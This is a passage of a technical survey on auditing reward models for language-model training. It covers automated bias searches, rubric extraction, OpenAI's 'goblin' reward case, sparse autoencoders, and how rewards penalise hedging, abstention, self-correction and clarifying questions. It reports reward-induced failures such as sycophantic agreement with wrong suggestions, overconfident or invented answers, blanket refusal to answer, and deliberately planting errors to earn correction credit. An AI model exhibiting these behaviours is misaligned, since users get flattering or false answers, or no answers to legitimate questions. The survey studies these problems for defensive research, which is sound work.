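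Even after this training, only 38 to 48 percent of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the models involved. Without the training, 35 to 38 percent of explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o passed both. Yet the trained models' explanations correctly predicted which reply the reward model preferred in 82 to 92 percent of pairs. An explanation can evidently match the reward model's choices well without identifying what changes its score, though imperfect rewrites probably caused some of the failures.

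He et al. identified six suspect traits, including padding, polished language and overly assertive wording, from 50 pairs of replies scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They then took pairs that people had already judged, added one of these traits to the losing reply, and retrained the reward model on the edited pairs. Its score on a test of resistance to being misled by such traits rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after retraining on the same amount of ordinary data.

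One of the six traits was giving numerical ranges of uncertainty, which can make an answer look more careful than it is. In the retraining data, the added ranges appear only in losing replies. A reward model could learn to penalize honest statements of uncertainty too, so correcting one bias could introduce the opposite one. This is an inference, and the categories in the test of resistance, such as sycophancy and off-topic text, don't measure it.

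### Turning a reward model into a rubric

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to summarize an entire reward model in readable form rather than look for individual traits. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that makes a language model judge replies the way the reward model does.

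For each pair of replies, the reward model gives a probability that the first is better, and the judge gives its own probability after reading the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimizes the average of

KL(reward model's probability, judge's probability)

over many pairs. Suppose the reward model gives the first reply a probability of 0.9. A judge that gives it 0.8 adds about 0.04 to the average, while a judge that gives it 0.5 adds about 0.37. The rubric thus has to reproduce strong preferences as strong ones, rather than just pick the same winners.

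Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write the rubrics, repeating four steps. First, the model writes a batch of candidate rubrics. The judge then applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the program scores how well the results agree with the reward model. Next, an update makes the model more likely to write rubrics like those that scored well. The program then uses the earlier attempts to rewrite the instructions for the next batch.

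Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models trained on different groups of people. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. On Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's judgments reached about 76 percent accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64 percent for rubrics trained on the users' choices. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. The table summarizes the biases listed in the rubrics.

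| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Concrete output such as code and lists; accepting the user's premise; a confident tone | Direct answers with few extras; a targeted question when something is unclear; short refusals |
| Penalized | Too much caution; refusing to guess; abstract explanations | Invented specifics; false claims of having done something; long menus of options |

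Population A's rubric also placed a high value on concrete output, even with minor inaccuracies. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on such a reward could produce a model that confidently delivers what the user asked for but makes more things up. The two groups saw different prompts and replies, so their preferences aren't the only source of the differences between the rubrics.

In another test, ARGO summarized a reward model trained on people's comparisons of web page designs. The resulting rubrics gave the most weight to content, layout and typography. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons didn't work.

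Unlike the automated bias search, a rubric lists penalties as well as rewards, so it can show an auditor that a reward model penalizes a useful behavior. But a rubric could easily leave out a penalty that rarely applies. Suppose asking a question decides the reward model's preference in 2 percent of pairs. A rubric that doesn't mention questions can lose at most 2 percentage points of agreement. Since even good rubrics disagreed with Population A's reward model on about 24 percent of pairs, training only weakly favors rubrics that mention questions.

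A rubric is a hypothesis about the reward model until someone tests it, for example with rewritten replies. Sodhi and colleagues don't yet know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and then training a language model with the edited rubric would remove the corresponding behavior.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) connects a bias in a real reward signal to the behavior of models that millions of people were using. The models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI noticed this at the time but didn't find it especially alarming.

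The habit grew more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting accounted for 2.5 percent of all replies but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per reply with the setting as without it.

OpenAI then looked for the cause in the rewards. It used its coding agent Codex to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. Two outputs for the same task can differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning a creature, and the percentage doesn't measure how large the bonus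 was. But the result agreed with the pattern among users, and mentions rose during training.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without them. According to OpenAI, a style learned in one setting can spread to others, especially if engineers reuse the model's outputs as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. An audit that tests a reward only on the prompts where it applies could therefore miss much of its effect.

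OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But by then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit. The company added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid such creatures.

An automated bias search might not have caught this problem sooner. A single goblin in a reply is harmless, and OpenAI says it could even be charming, so a judge comparing two replies might well have preferred the one with the goblin. The trait would then have failed the condition J(A) < 0.5. The fault became apparent only when the same metaphor kept appearing across many conversations.

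The case shows that a small stylistic bias in a reward can change what a trained system does. But mentioning goblins doesn't prevent a model from doing its job, so the bias didn't rule out any strategy. The investigation also began because users and employees noticed too many goblins. If a reward had taught the model to stop asking useful questions, people would have had to notice that the questions were missing. The participants who judged a Pong program from a few critical states were much worse at noticing that something was missing than at noticing a wrong action.

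### Looking inside the reward model

All of these methods work from the reward model's inputs and outputs, but a sparse autoencoder lets an auditor examine its internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. The autoencoder learns to rebuild that list by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. The auditor reads the texts in which a feature is most active, guesses what it represents, then removes it to see how the reward changes.

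Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders with 32,000 features at each of six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Among the features they found, one for telling users that they were right raised the reward, while those for web addresses and for "I don't know" lowered it. In one example, removing the "I don't know" feature raised a reply's reward from 4.79 to 6.02.

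A reader of the post counted how often such phrases appeared in the preference data. In 199 pairs, web addresses beginning with "https" appeared only in the preferred reply, and in 940 pairs they appeared only in the rejected reply. For "I don't know," the counts were 165 and 230. The penalties therefore matched patterns in the data, but the pattern for "I don't know" was weak.

Removing the features usually didn't close the whole gap in reward between two replies, so other parts of the reward model must have contributed. Riggs and Brinkmann examined only the 2,000 pairs of replies with the largest differences in reward. A commenter asked whether reading high-scoring replies and editing them by hand would have revealed the same biases. Riggs and Brinkmann did not run that comparison, though Riggs argued that features can show when an edit has accidentally changed something else that affects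 the reward.

Later studies have made the search for features more systematic. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how much more active each of 16,384 features was in preferred replies than in rejected ones. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences, and 32 qualified as clearly related to safety. Shi and colleagues used these features to choose a small share of training pairs, reversed the labels, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The new models did much worse on safety and about as well as before on general chat. This shows that the features identify data that matters to a reward model, but Shi and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the altered rewards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model itself, so that an auditor can trace each score to a small number of features.

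The same tool can reveal problems in preference data before anyone trains a reward model on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the differences between the two replies in each pair from seven widely used datasets. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. If both replies in every pair answer directly, the dataset can't measure whether people would prefer a question. The score for asking a question then depends on how the reward model extrapolates, much as the robot feeding reward depended on extrapolation for positions behind the mouth.

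In one dataset, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions won 7 percentage points more often, after adjusting for length. In another, from a public website where users compare chatbots, replies that refused a request were 31 points less likely to win. These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before drawing conclusions. Using about four active features per pair of replies, their method achieved 67 percent of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices, so it still misses much of what reward models learn.

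### Finding a needed behavior that scores too low

The methods differ in whether they could find a behavior that a reward model undervalues.

| Method | Behavior scored too high | Needed behavior scored too low |
|---|---|---|
| Token sweep | Yes | Only if it fits in one token |
| Automated bias search | Yes | Only if it is the direct alternative to a trait that the search finds |
| Trained explainer | Yes | Only if it is the direct alternative to a trait that the explainer names |
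| Rubric | Yes | Yes, if it affects enough pairs |
| Tracing a habit back to its reward | Yes | Only if someone notices that the behavior is missing |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Yes, if it occurs in the texts examined |

An auditor could reverse the automated search with few changes. Wang and colleagues point out that their setup can compare any two models, so the auditor could swap the roles and look for traits with R(A) < 0 and J(A) > 0.5. The language model that suggests traits would have to look for good features in low-scoring replies. The auditor would also have to sample from models that sometimes show the needed behavior and let the rewriter replace a whole reply.

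The search would have to use prompts that call for the behavior. Suppose that one prompt in ten is ambiguous, and that the judge prefers a clarifying question to a direct answer on 90 percent of the ambiguous prompts and 10 percent of the others. Across all prompts, the judge prefers the question 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time, so the search would discard it as a bad trait. On the ambiguous prompts alone, the figure is 90 percent, and the search would keep the question if the reward model scored it below a direct answer.

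An auditor who suspects a particular penalty can skip the search and test for it directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models this way and found that a bias toward overconfidence persists.

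## Useful behaviors that language reward models score down

Some useful behaviors look like failures to someone judging a single reply or step, such as when a language model admits that it's unsure, declines to answer, withdraws something it has written, or asks a question before answering. Researchers have studied how reward functions score each of these behaviors, and in some cases simple arithmetic shows when the behavior no longer increases the expected reward.

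### Admitting uncertainty

Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models, four recent and one older, scored hedging. They used pairs of replies that gave the same answer to the same question. One reply began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is," and the other just stated the answer. The questions came from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

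A good reward model would rank direct right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and finally direct wrong answers. Some penalty for hedging a right answer is reasonable, because hedging makes the reply less useful. But all five models also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6 percent.

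To see what this does to a trained system, take all the questions on which a language model is right with probability p. Let c be the reward that a hedge costs when the answer is right, and w the reward it costs when the answer is wrong. Hedging on all of these questions lowers the average reward by

p · c + (1 − p) · w

If c and w are both positive, this loss is positive for every p. If w is negative, meaning that a hedge improves the score of a wrong answer, hedging raises the expected score whenever p is below −w / (c − w).

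The table uses invented scores to compare the two cases. The good reward gives 3 for a direct right answer, 2 for a hedged right one, 1 for a hedged wrong one and 0 for a direct wrong one. The biased reward swaps the last two scores.

| Chance of being right | Good reward, direct | Good reward, hedged | Biased reward, direct | Biased reward, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
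| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Under the good reward, hedging scores higher than sounding certain when the model's confidence is below 50 percent. The biased reward scores hedging 1 point lower than sounding certain at every level of confidence, so even a perfectly calibrated language model would get the highest reward by sounding certain. The biased reward therefore rules out hedging, though a penalty for departing from a reference model would preserve a few hedges.

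Real reward models do not always score the hedged reply lower. When Fein and colleagues measured how often each kind of reply won, the hedged reply won on some questions. The calculation applies to any group of questions on which hedging lowers the average reward for both right and wrong answers.

Fein and colleagues also found a fairly simple repair. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over hedged replies, did the same for direct replies, and used the difference as the direction representing hedging. Removing each activation's component along that direction reduced the bias in all five models, and their average accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed at 70.1 percent. After the repair, each model scored direct answers higher on questions it could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions it got wrong. A language model trained on such a reward might therefore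 learn to hedge on questions the reward model gets wrong, which may not be the ones the language model gets wrong, though they didn't train one to test this.

A related test shows that such a repair needs tuning. Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to right and wrong answers and checked whether the label each reward model scored highest tracked correctness. Fully removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model. For the model with the highest initial correlation, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength left it unchanged. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for all five models.

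### Contradicting the user

A language model sometimes has to tell users that they are wrong. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that do this. They used only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the best of the five models preferred it 24 percent of the time. Another recent model preferred it 58 percent of the time, and the older model 63 percent.

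On those questions, the suggestion made the reward model score agreement highest, even though it otherwise judged them correctly. Removing a single direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but only with side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. Fein and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with information the reward model needs.

### When "I don't know" pays

A reply of "I don't know" contains no answer, so whether it pays depends on how its score compares with the scores for right and wrong answers. A common rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A program applies this rule by checking the answer, so it isn't a learned reward function and its threshold is exact. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns an average of

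p − λ(1 − p)

which is above 0 as long as λ is below p / (1 − p). Equivalently, answering pays when p is above λ / (1 + λ). If wrong answers carry no penalty, λ is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right beats admitting ignorance.

An auditor could make the same calculation for a learned reward by measuring its average scores for right answers (a), wrong answers (w) and "I don't know" (u). As long as right answers score above wrong ones, abstaining scores higher on average than answering when p, the chance of answering correctly, is below (u − w) / (a − w). If u is lower than w, this threshold is negative, so abstaining never scores higher. The reward model in the rubric study that penalized refusing to guess would be a natural candidate for this test.

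Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the exact rule on a small language model solving grade-school math problems. Before training, 70.1 percent of the model's answers were correct, so the threshold was λ = 0.701 / 0.299 ≈ 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value and measured how often it abstained on 500 new problems. Before training, it had abstained on 2 percent.

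| Penalty λ | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The third run was above the threshold, but the model kept answering. Its accuracy on the training problems passed 75 percent within 40 steps, so answering began to increase its reward on average before the model had stopped doing it. In the runs with the largest penalty, accuracy reached only 80 and 77 percent, and the model stopped answering.

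Under the largest penalty, the model abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If it could solve such a problem 98 percent of the time, answering would earn 0.98 − 9.38 × 0.02 ≈ 0.79 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. The best policy under this reward answers the easy problems and abstains on the hard ones, so the penalty didn't rule out answering, and the collapse was a failure of training.

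The training algorithm helps explain this. It compares eight sampled replies to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all eight say "I don't know," they score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Learning to abstain on hard problems can also make the model abstain on easy ones.

### Models that answer whatever the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 finished models, among the leading ones of the time and including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science. In the prompt, they stated the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed the model to abstain and told it to maximize its expected score. The penalties ranged from 1 to 100.

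The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time while getting more than 10 percent of their answers wrong, and larger penalties for wrong answers hardly changed either rate. At a penalty of 100, answering has a positive expected score only above 99 percent confidence. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10 percent of the time averages 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1, while one that always abstains scores 0.

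Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards any answer over none. That explanation fits the threshold at λ = 0, but they observed only the models' behavior, not the rewards that produced it. So they trained smaller models themselves with the three-part rule. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a model trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15 percent wrong. A model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60 percent of the hard puzzles and 10 percent of the easy ones, and errors fell below 2 percent.

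At a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97 percent around step 80, then fell to 10 percent by step 300. Stopping the run at step 80 would have wrongly suggested that the penalty had ruled out answering. At a penalty of 20, the puzzle model ended up abstaining on everything. The math runs at a penalty of 9.38 lasted only 100 steps, so the model could conceivably have recovered later, though by then it was producing almost no answers to learn from.

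The results were less clear-cut on harder mathematics problems with a larger model. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent of the total, but the model then abstained on 34 percent of the problems.

### Correcting an error partway through

A process reward model scores each step of a written line of reasoning. Its training labels often follow a first-error rule, which counts steps as right until the first mistake and wrong from then on. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the rule by treating any continuation of a faulty line of reasoning as faulty. The rule is useful for finding where a solution went wrong, but it gives no credit for correcting the mistake.

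A model that makes a mistake while multiplying 17 by 24 can notice and fix it, or carry on to a wrong answer. *Beyond the First Error*, a 2025 paper on reasoning that includes self-correction, proposes changing how steps are labeled, so that a step that builds on a mistake is wrong, while a step that corrects the mistake or makes a sound new start is right.

| Step | First-error rule | Correction-aware rule |
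|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | right | right |
| 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78 | wrong | wrong |
| Fix: 17 × 4 is 68, not 78 | wrong | right |
| Fix, continued: 340 + 68 = 408 | wrong | right |
| No fix: 340 + 78 = 418 | wrong | wrong |

If each right step scores 1 and each wrong step scores −1, the first-error rule gives the corrected solution −2 and the uncorrected one −1, because the correction takes an extra step. For the corrected solution to score higher, the reward for a right final answer would have to exceed 1, or exceed k if the correction took k extra steps. Under the correction-aware rule, the corrected solution scores 2 and the uncorrected one still scores −1.

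Another repair would keep the first-error rule but score only the steps that the final answer still depends on. This would exclude the withdrawn claim that 17 × 4 = 78, and the remaining steps contain no error. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis but say that their method extends to it through a simple transformation.

Some reward models have the problem built into their formula. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, estimate for each step the probability h that the reasoning has just entered a state from which it can't reach the right answer. A solution's score is the product of (1 − h) over its steps. If h is 0.9 at a mistaken step, the score drops to 0.1 or lower, and no later step can raise it, even one that corrects the mistake.

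Training partly offsets this because it pushes the score toward 1 for solutions that reach the right answer, including any that contain a mistake and its correction. With enough such examples, the reward model could learn to give a fixable mistake a low h. But the reward for each step is log(1 − h), which is never positive, so correcting a mistake gives a higher total reward only if the extra steps reduce the total by less than continuing with the mistake would.

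Monte Carlo labels lead to the opposite error. A language model continues from a step several times, and the step is labeled by how many of the continuations reach the right answer. A mistaken step can then count as right because a later step repairs it. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They used a second language model to find continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step, and stopped counting those in the step's favor.

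They compared the labels with human judgments using F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of true positives that the labels find. For continuations from one general-purpose model, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They also trained reward models on the labels and tested them on finding errors in mathematical solutions. The average score was 30.4 with the original labels and 44.3 with the new ones. It reached 57.4 when the reward model also revised doubtful labels during training.

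The reward models then picked one of eight solutions to each new problem. The one trained on the original labels picked a correct answer 71.5 percent of the time, slightly below the 72.7 percent from generating a single solution without a reward model. With both improvements, the rate was 75.9 percent, about the same as taking the most common of the eight answers.

These results show that self-correction affects label quality, but Xie and colleagues take credit away from the mistake without adding any for the recovery. Better error detection therefore doesn't establish that a model trained on the reward would correct itself more often. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) similarly criticizes existing methods for either intervening after an error is complete or just discouraging wrong outputs. It also cites studies in which self-correction made results worse on harder benchmarks, so penalizing it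 isn't always a mistake.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes a reward that scores each thought separately. If the final answer is right, the reward adds a fixed amount for each correct thought and subtracts the same amount for each incorrect one. If the answer is wrong, it penalizes only the thoughts directly responsible for the error.

The size of the credit for corrections matters too. If a correction earned 2 points and a mistake lost 1, a model could gain a point each time it made a mistake on purpose and fixed it, much as the generously trained agents gained reward by going in circles. Making the two amounts equal removes that gain, but if the rewards are added up, a model could still raise its total by padding a solution with correct but unnecessary steps.

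### Asking before answering

A clarifying question helps only after the user replies, so its value depends on how much of the conversation the reward covers. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, answering the intended one is worth 1, answering the other is worth 0, and an extra turn subtracts 0.1. If the likelier meaning has a probability of 0.6, guessing yields 0.6 on average, while asking first and then answering correctly yields 0.9. Asking is better whenever the likelier meaning has a probability below 0.9, and guessing is better above that.

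If the reward covers only the first reply, it leaves out the 1 for the eventual answer. The question then gets only the score the judge gives it on its own, which may be very low if the judge wanted an answer. With the usual single-reply training, such a reward can rule out asking a question even when that would have been the best choice. Judges can prevent this by scoring the question according to the conversation it is likely to lead to.

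In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang (2024) suspected that ordinary preference data lacks this foresight because annotators judge each reply only on the conversation up to that point. The earlier finding that direct advice beat clarifying questions in one preference dataset is consistent with this. Zhang compared ordinary labels with labels based on simulated future turns, where a question counts as good if it lets the model give each user the answer that fits what they meant. On ambiguous factual questions, the labels based on simulated turns improved F1 by 5 percent, measured against the answers to the different interpretations. The same approach could train a model to answer directly when no clarification was needed.

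This is direct evidence that the labeling horizon matters, though the improvement is modest. It doesn't isolate a flaw in a learned reward function, because the method, as *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes it, trains the language model directly on the preferences, leaving no separate reward for an auditor to inspect. *Let Me Clarify* adds that clarifying questions remain rare in practice and that a request may be ambiguous to one user and clear to another. The 0.9 threshold in the example would therefore vary from person to person.

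Later systems use the whole conversation as well. One of them, CollabLLM (2025), rewards replies by their effects on simulated future turns, according to *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026). The 2026 paper tests whether a model asks on exactly the ambiguous turns, and whether it stops after as many questions as an optimal questioner would need. Its model learns when to ask from success at the task. The model receives as input how much information a question would yield but earns no reward for it, which removes one incentive to ask questions for their own sake.

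Adding up single-reply rewards would be a poor way to score a longer conversation, because the sum rewards extra turns. Suppose that a reward model gives a clarifying question 0.2, a well-aimed answer 0.95 and a guess at an ambiguous request 0.6. When the request is ambiguous, asking and then answering earns 1.15 and guessing earns 0.6, so the sum correctly favors asking. But when the request is clear, a pointless question followed by the answer still earns 1.15, while a direct answer earns 0.95. Averaging the two scores would also fail, because asking would get 0.575 and lose to guessing even when the request is ambiguous. An auditor should instead compare the outcomes of complete conversations and subtract a realistic penalty for the user's time.

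Asking a clarifying question is necessary when a request has too many possible meanings to cover, or when the model has to act on one of them and can't undo the action. If a request has two meanings and both answers are short, the model can give both instead.

### Paying too much for caution

Correcting a bias in a reward model can introduce the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data selected to remove a preference for long replies, penalize length instead. On grade-school math problems, these models can score a short wrong answer above a long correct one, so a model trained on them could learn to leave out useful explanation.

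The penalty for saying "I don't know" at the wrong time matters as much as the reward for saying it at the right time. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model on a mix of ordinary questions and questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as one that used an undefined variable. On the unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and correctly naming what was missing earned another 0.7. On the answerable ones, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0, and they varied the penalty for "I don't know."

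| Training | Right answers, answerable questions | "I don't know," answerable questions | "I don't know," unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model abstained on more than a third of them, because abstaining can earn more on average even when a question is probably answerable. Suppose the model has a 50 percent chance of answering an answerable question correctly and an 80 percent chance of naming the missing information in an unanswerable one. Abstaining on an unanswerable question then earns 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86 on average. With no penalty, abstaining is the better choice once the estimated chance that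 the question is unanswerable reaches 37 percent. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 64 percent.

The last row shows the opposite failure. The model trained without unanswerable questions answered the most questions correctly but almost never replied that a question had no answer. Liang and colleagues' results therefore depend on the mix of training questions as well as on the reward for each reply.

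Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar upper limit in a task where a model had to say whether a program was correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed reward, because no test can prove that a program has no bugs. On a buggy program, the verdict "buggy" earned a different reward, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. Reporting a bug therefore earns more on average when its reward, multiplied by the chance of finding such an input, is greater than the reward for "correct."

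They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model once at each of several ratios between these two quantities. Before training, the model recognized 66 percent of new buggy programs and 80 percent of correct ones. After training at a ratio of 0.95, it called every buggy program correct. At a ratio of 2, it recognized 74 percent of buggy programs and 79 percent of correct ones. At a ratio of 3, it recognized 93 percent of buggy programs but only 45 percent of correct ones, because learning to call some programs buggy made it more likely to call any program buggy.

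Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward and reducing it once the model gets better at the harder behavior. They tried this on a logic task in which the honest verdict was that a statement did not follow from given rules. In three runs that began with a phase rewarding only verdicts with a valid justification, the model stayed honest on at least 67 percent of such statements after they lowered the reward. In three runs that used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to 4–15 percent within 40 steps and recovered to only 20–47 percent by the end.

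## What inspection cannot certify, and tests by training

An auditor can check a learned reward on thousands of examples, find almost no errors, and still miss that the best policy under it avoids a necessary strategy. The examples the auditor inspects are the audit distribution, while a policy trained on the reward produces different inputs, the policy-induced distribution. An error that is rare among the inspected examples can determine what that policy does.

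### How a tiny average error can cost everything

A limit on a reward model's expected error doesn't in general guarantee low regret, which is how much less true return a policy gets than the best possible policy. This is how *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025).

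The corridor, where only one of the 64 possible sequences of six presses reaches the goal, shows how this can happen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, and the data come from an agent that presses at random. If the learned reward is correct except that it gives −1 for entering the goal, it is wrong on one step in 384, and its average error is 2/384, or about 0.005. But the best policy under this reward avoids the goal and earns no true return.

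In a longer corridor that requires 20 exact presses, a random agent completes the working plan about once in a million episodes. The same mistake now produces an average error of about one ten-millionth, but the loss is as large as before. No fixed error threshold is low enough for every corridor, though a given corridor does have a safe one. In the six-press corridor, an average error below 1/384 is too small to let any failing sequence outscore the working plan, but an auditor can't calculate that threshold without knowing how rare the working plan is in the data.

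A penalty for departing from a reference model doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that the reference model asks a clarifying question in one of every 1,000 replies to ambiguous prompts, that a question deserves a reward 1 higher than a direct answer, and that the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. Under the true reward, the best policy asks a question 96 percent of the time. If the reward model instead scores questions 0.5 below direct answers, the best policy asks about 7 times in a million. Yet the reward model's average error on the reference model's replies is only 0.0015. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this difficulty in general terms. Engineers fit the reward to reference data but need it to be accurate on the replies that the optimized policy produces most often.

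One response is to keep refitting the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by giving more weight to training replies that the policy has become more likely to produce. This clearly improved on baseline methods in summarization and chatbot tasks. It probably wouldn't restore an excluded strategy, though, because once a policy has stopped asking questions, the training examples that contain questions get almost no weight.

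### Removing one bias at a time

Engineers often respond to an audit by correcting the bias it found, and Lamparth and colleagues study what happens next. The simplest correction measures how strongly the reward depends on one feature, such as length, and subtracts that part:

corrected reward = reward − g · length

Here g is the coefficient of length in the best linear prediction of the reward from a list of features, computed on the audit distribution. On that distribution, the corrected reward has no linear dependence on length, and its dependence on the other listed features is unchanged. The corrected reward therefore passes an audit for length bias by construction. But training responds to the reward on the policy's own replies, where the features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap.

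One test classifies a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether the true reward went up or down, and on whether the policy changed in a feature that shouldn't matter, such as how confident it sounds.

| True reward | No other such feature changes | Another such feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
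| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The same correction method can also belong in different cells when engineers compute g on different audit sets, such as one labeled by people and one labeled by a language model.

### Four outcomes with one audit result

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every inspected reply.

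The proof uses an example in which three numbers, called length, confidence and quality, describe each reply. The learned reward is their sum, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. The four cases share an audit set in which the three numbers are uncorrelated. They differ only in the reference model, whose replies may show correlations that the audit set lacks.

With β = 1, removing length from the reward lowers the policy's average confidence by the correlation between length and confidence across the reference model's replies, and lowers its average quality by the correlation between length and quality across those replies.

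| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference model's longer replies are usually better, so rewarding length also raised quality, and the correction removes that benefit. Every benchmark run on the audit set gives the same result in all four cases because the replies and their scores are identical.

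The theorem depends on the audit set differing from the reference model's own replies. An auditor who samples replies from the reference model and knows β can use the formula for the best policy to reweight them and estimate what training would produce. This estimate is unreliable when the trained policy would favor replies that the reference model rarely gives. In the example with clarifying questions, a sample of 1,000 replies would contain about one question, and nearly the whole estimate would depend on it.

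Scores based only on rankings also miss changes in the reward's scale. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. With β = 0.1, doubling a reward deficit from 0.5 to 1 cuts the odds of a behavior by a further factor of about 148. Corrections usually change the scale, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting it before and after.

A second theorem shows that an auditor can tell the outcomes apart by also measuring the true reward and the other features on the replies of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, somebody still has to judge the quality of the replies and decide which features to track. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a pass rules out substitution only among the tracked features.

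Comparing the policies from before and after the correction can also miss an excluded strategy. If the original and corrected rewards both rule out asking questions, for example, neither policy asks any, and the comparison shows no change.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

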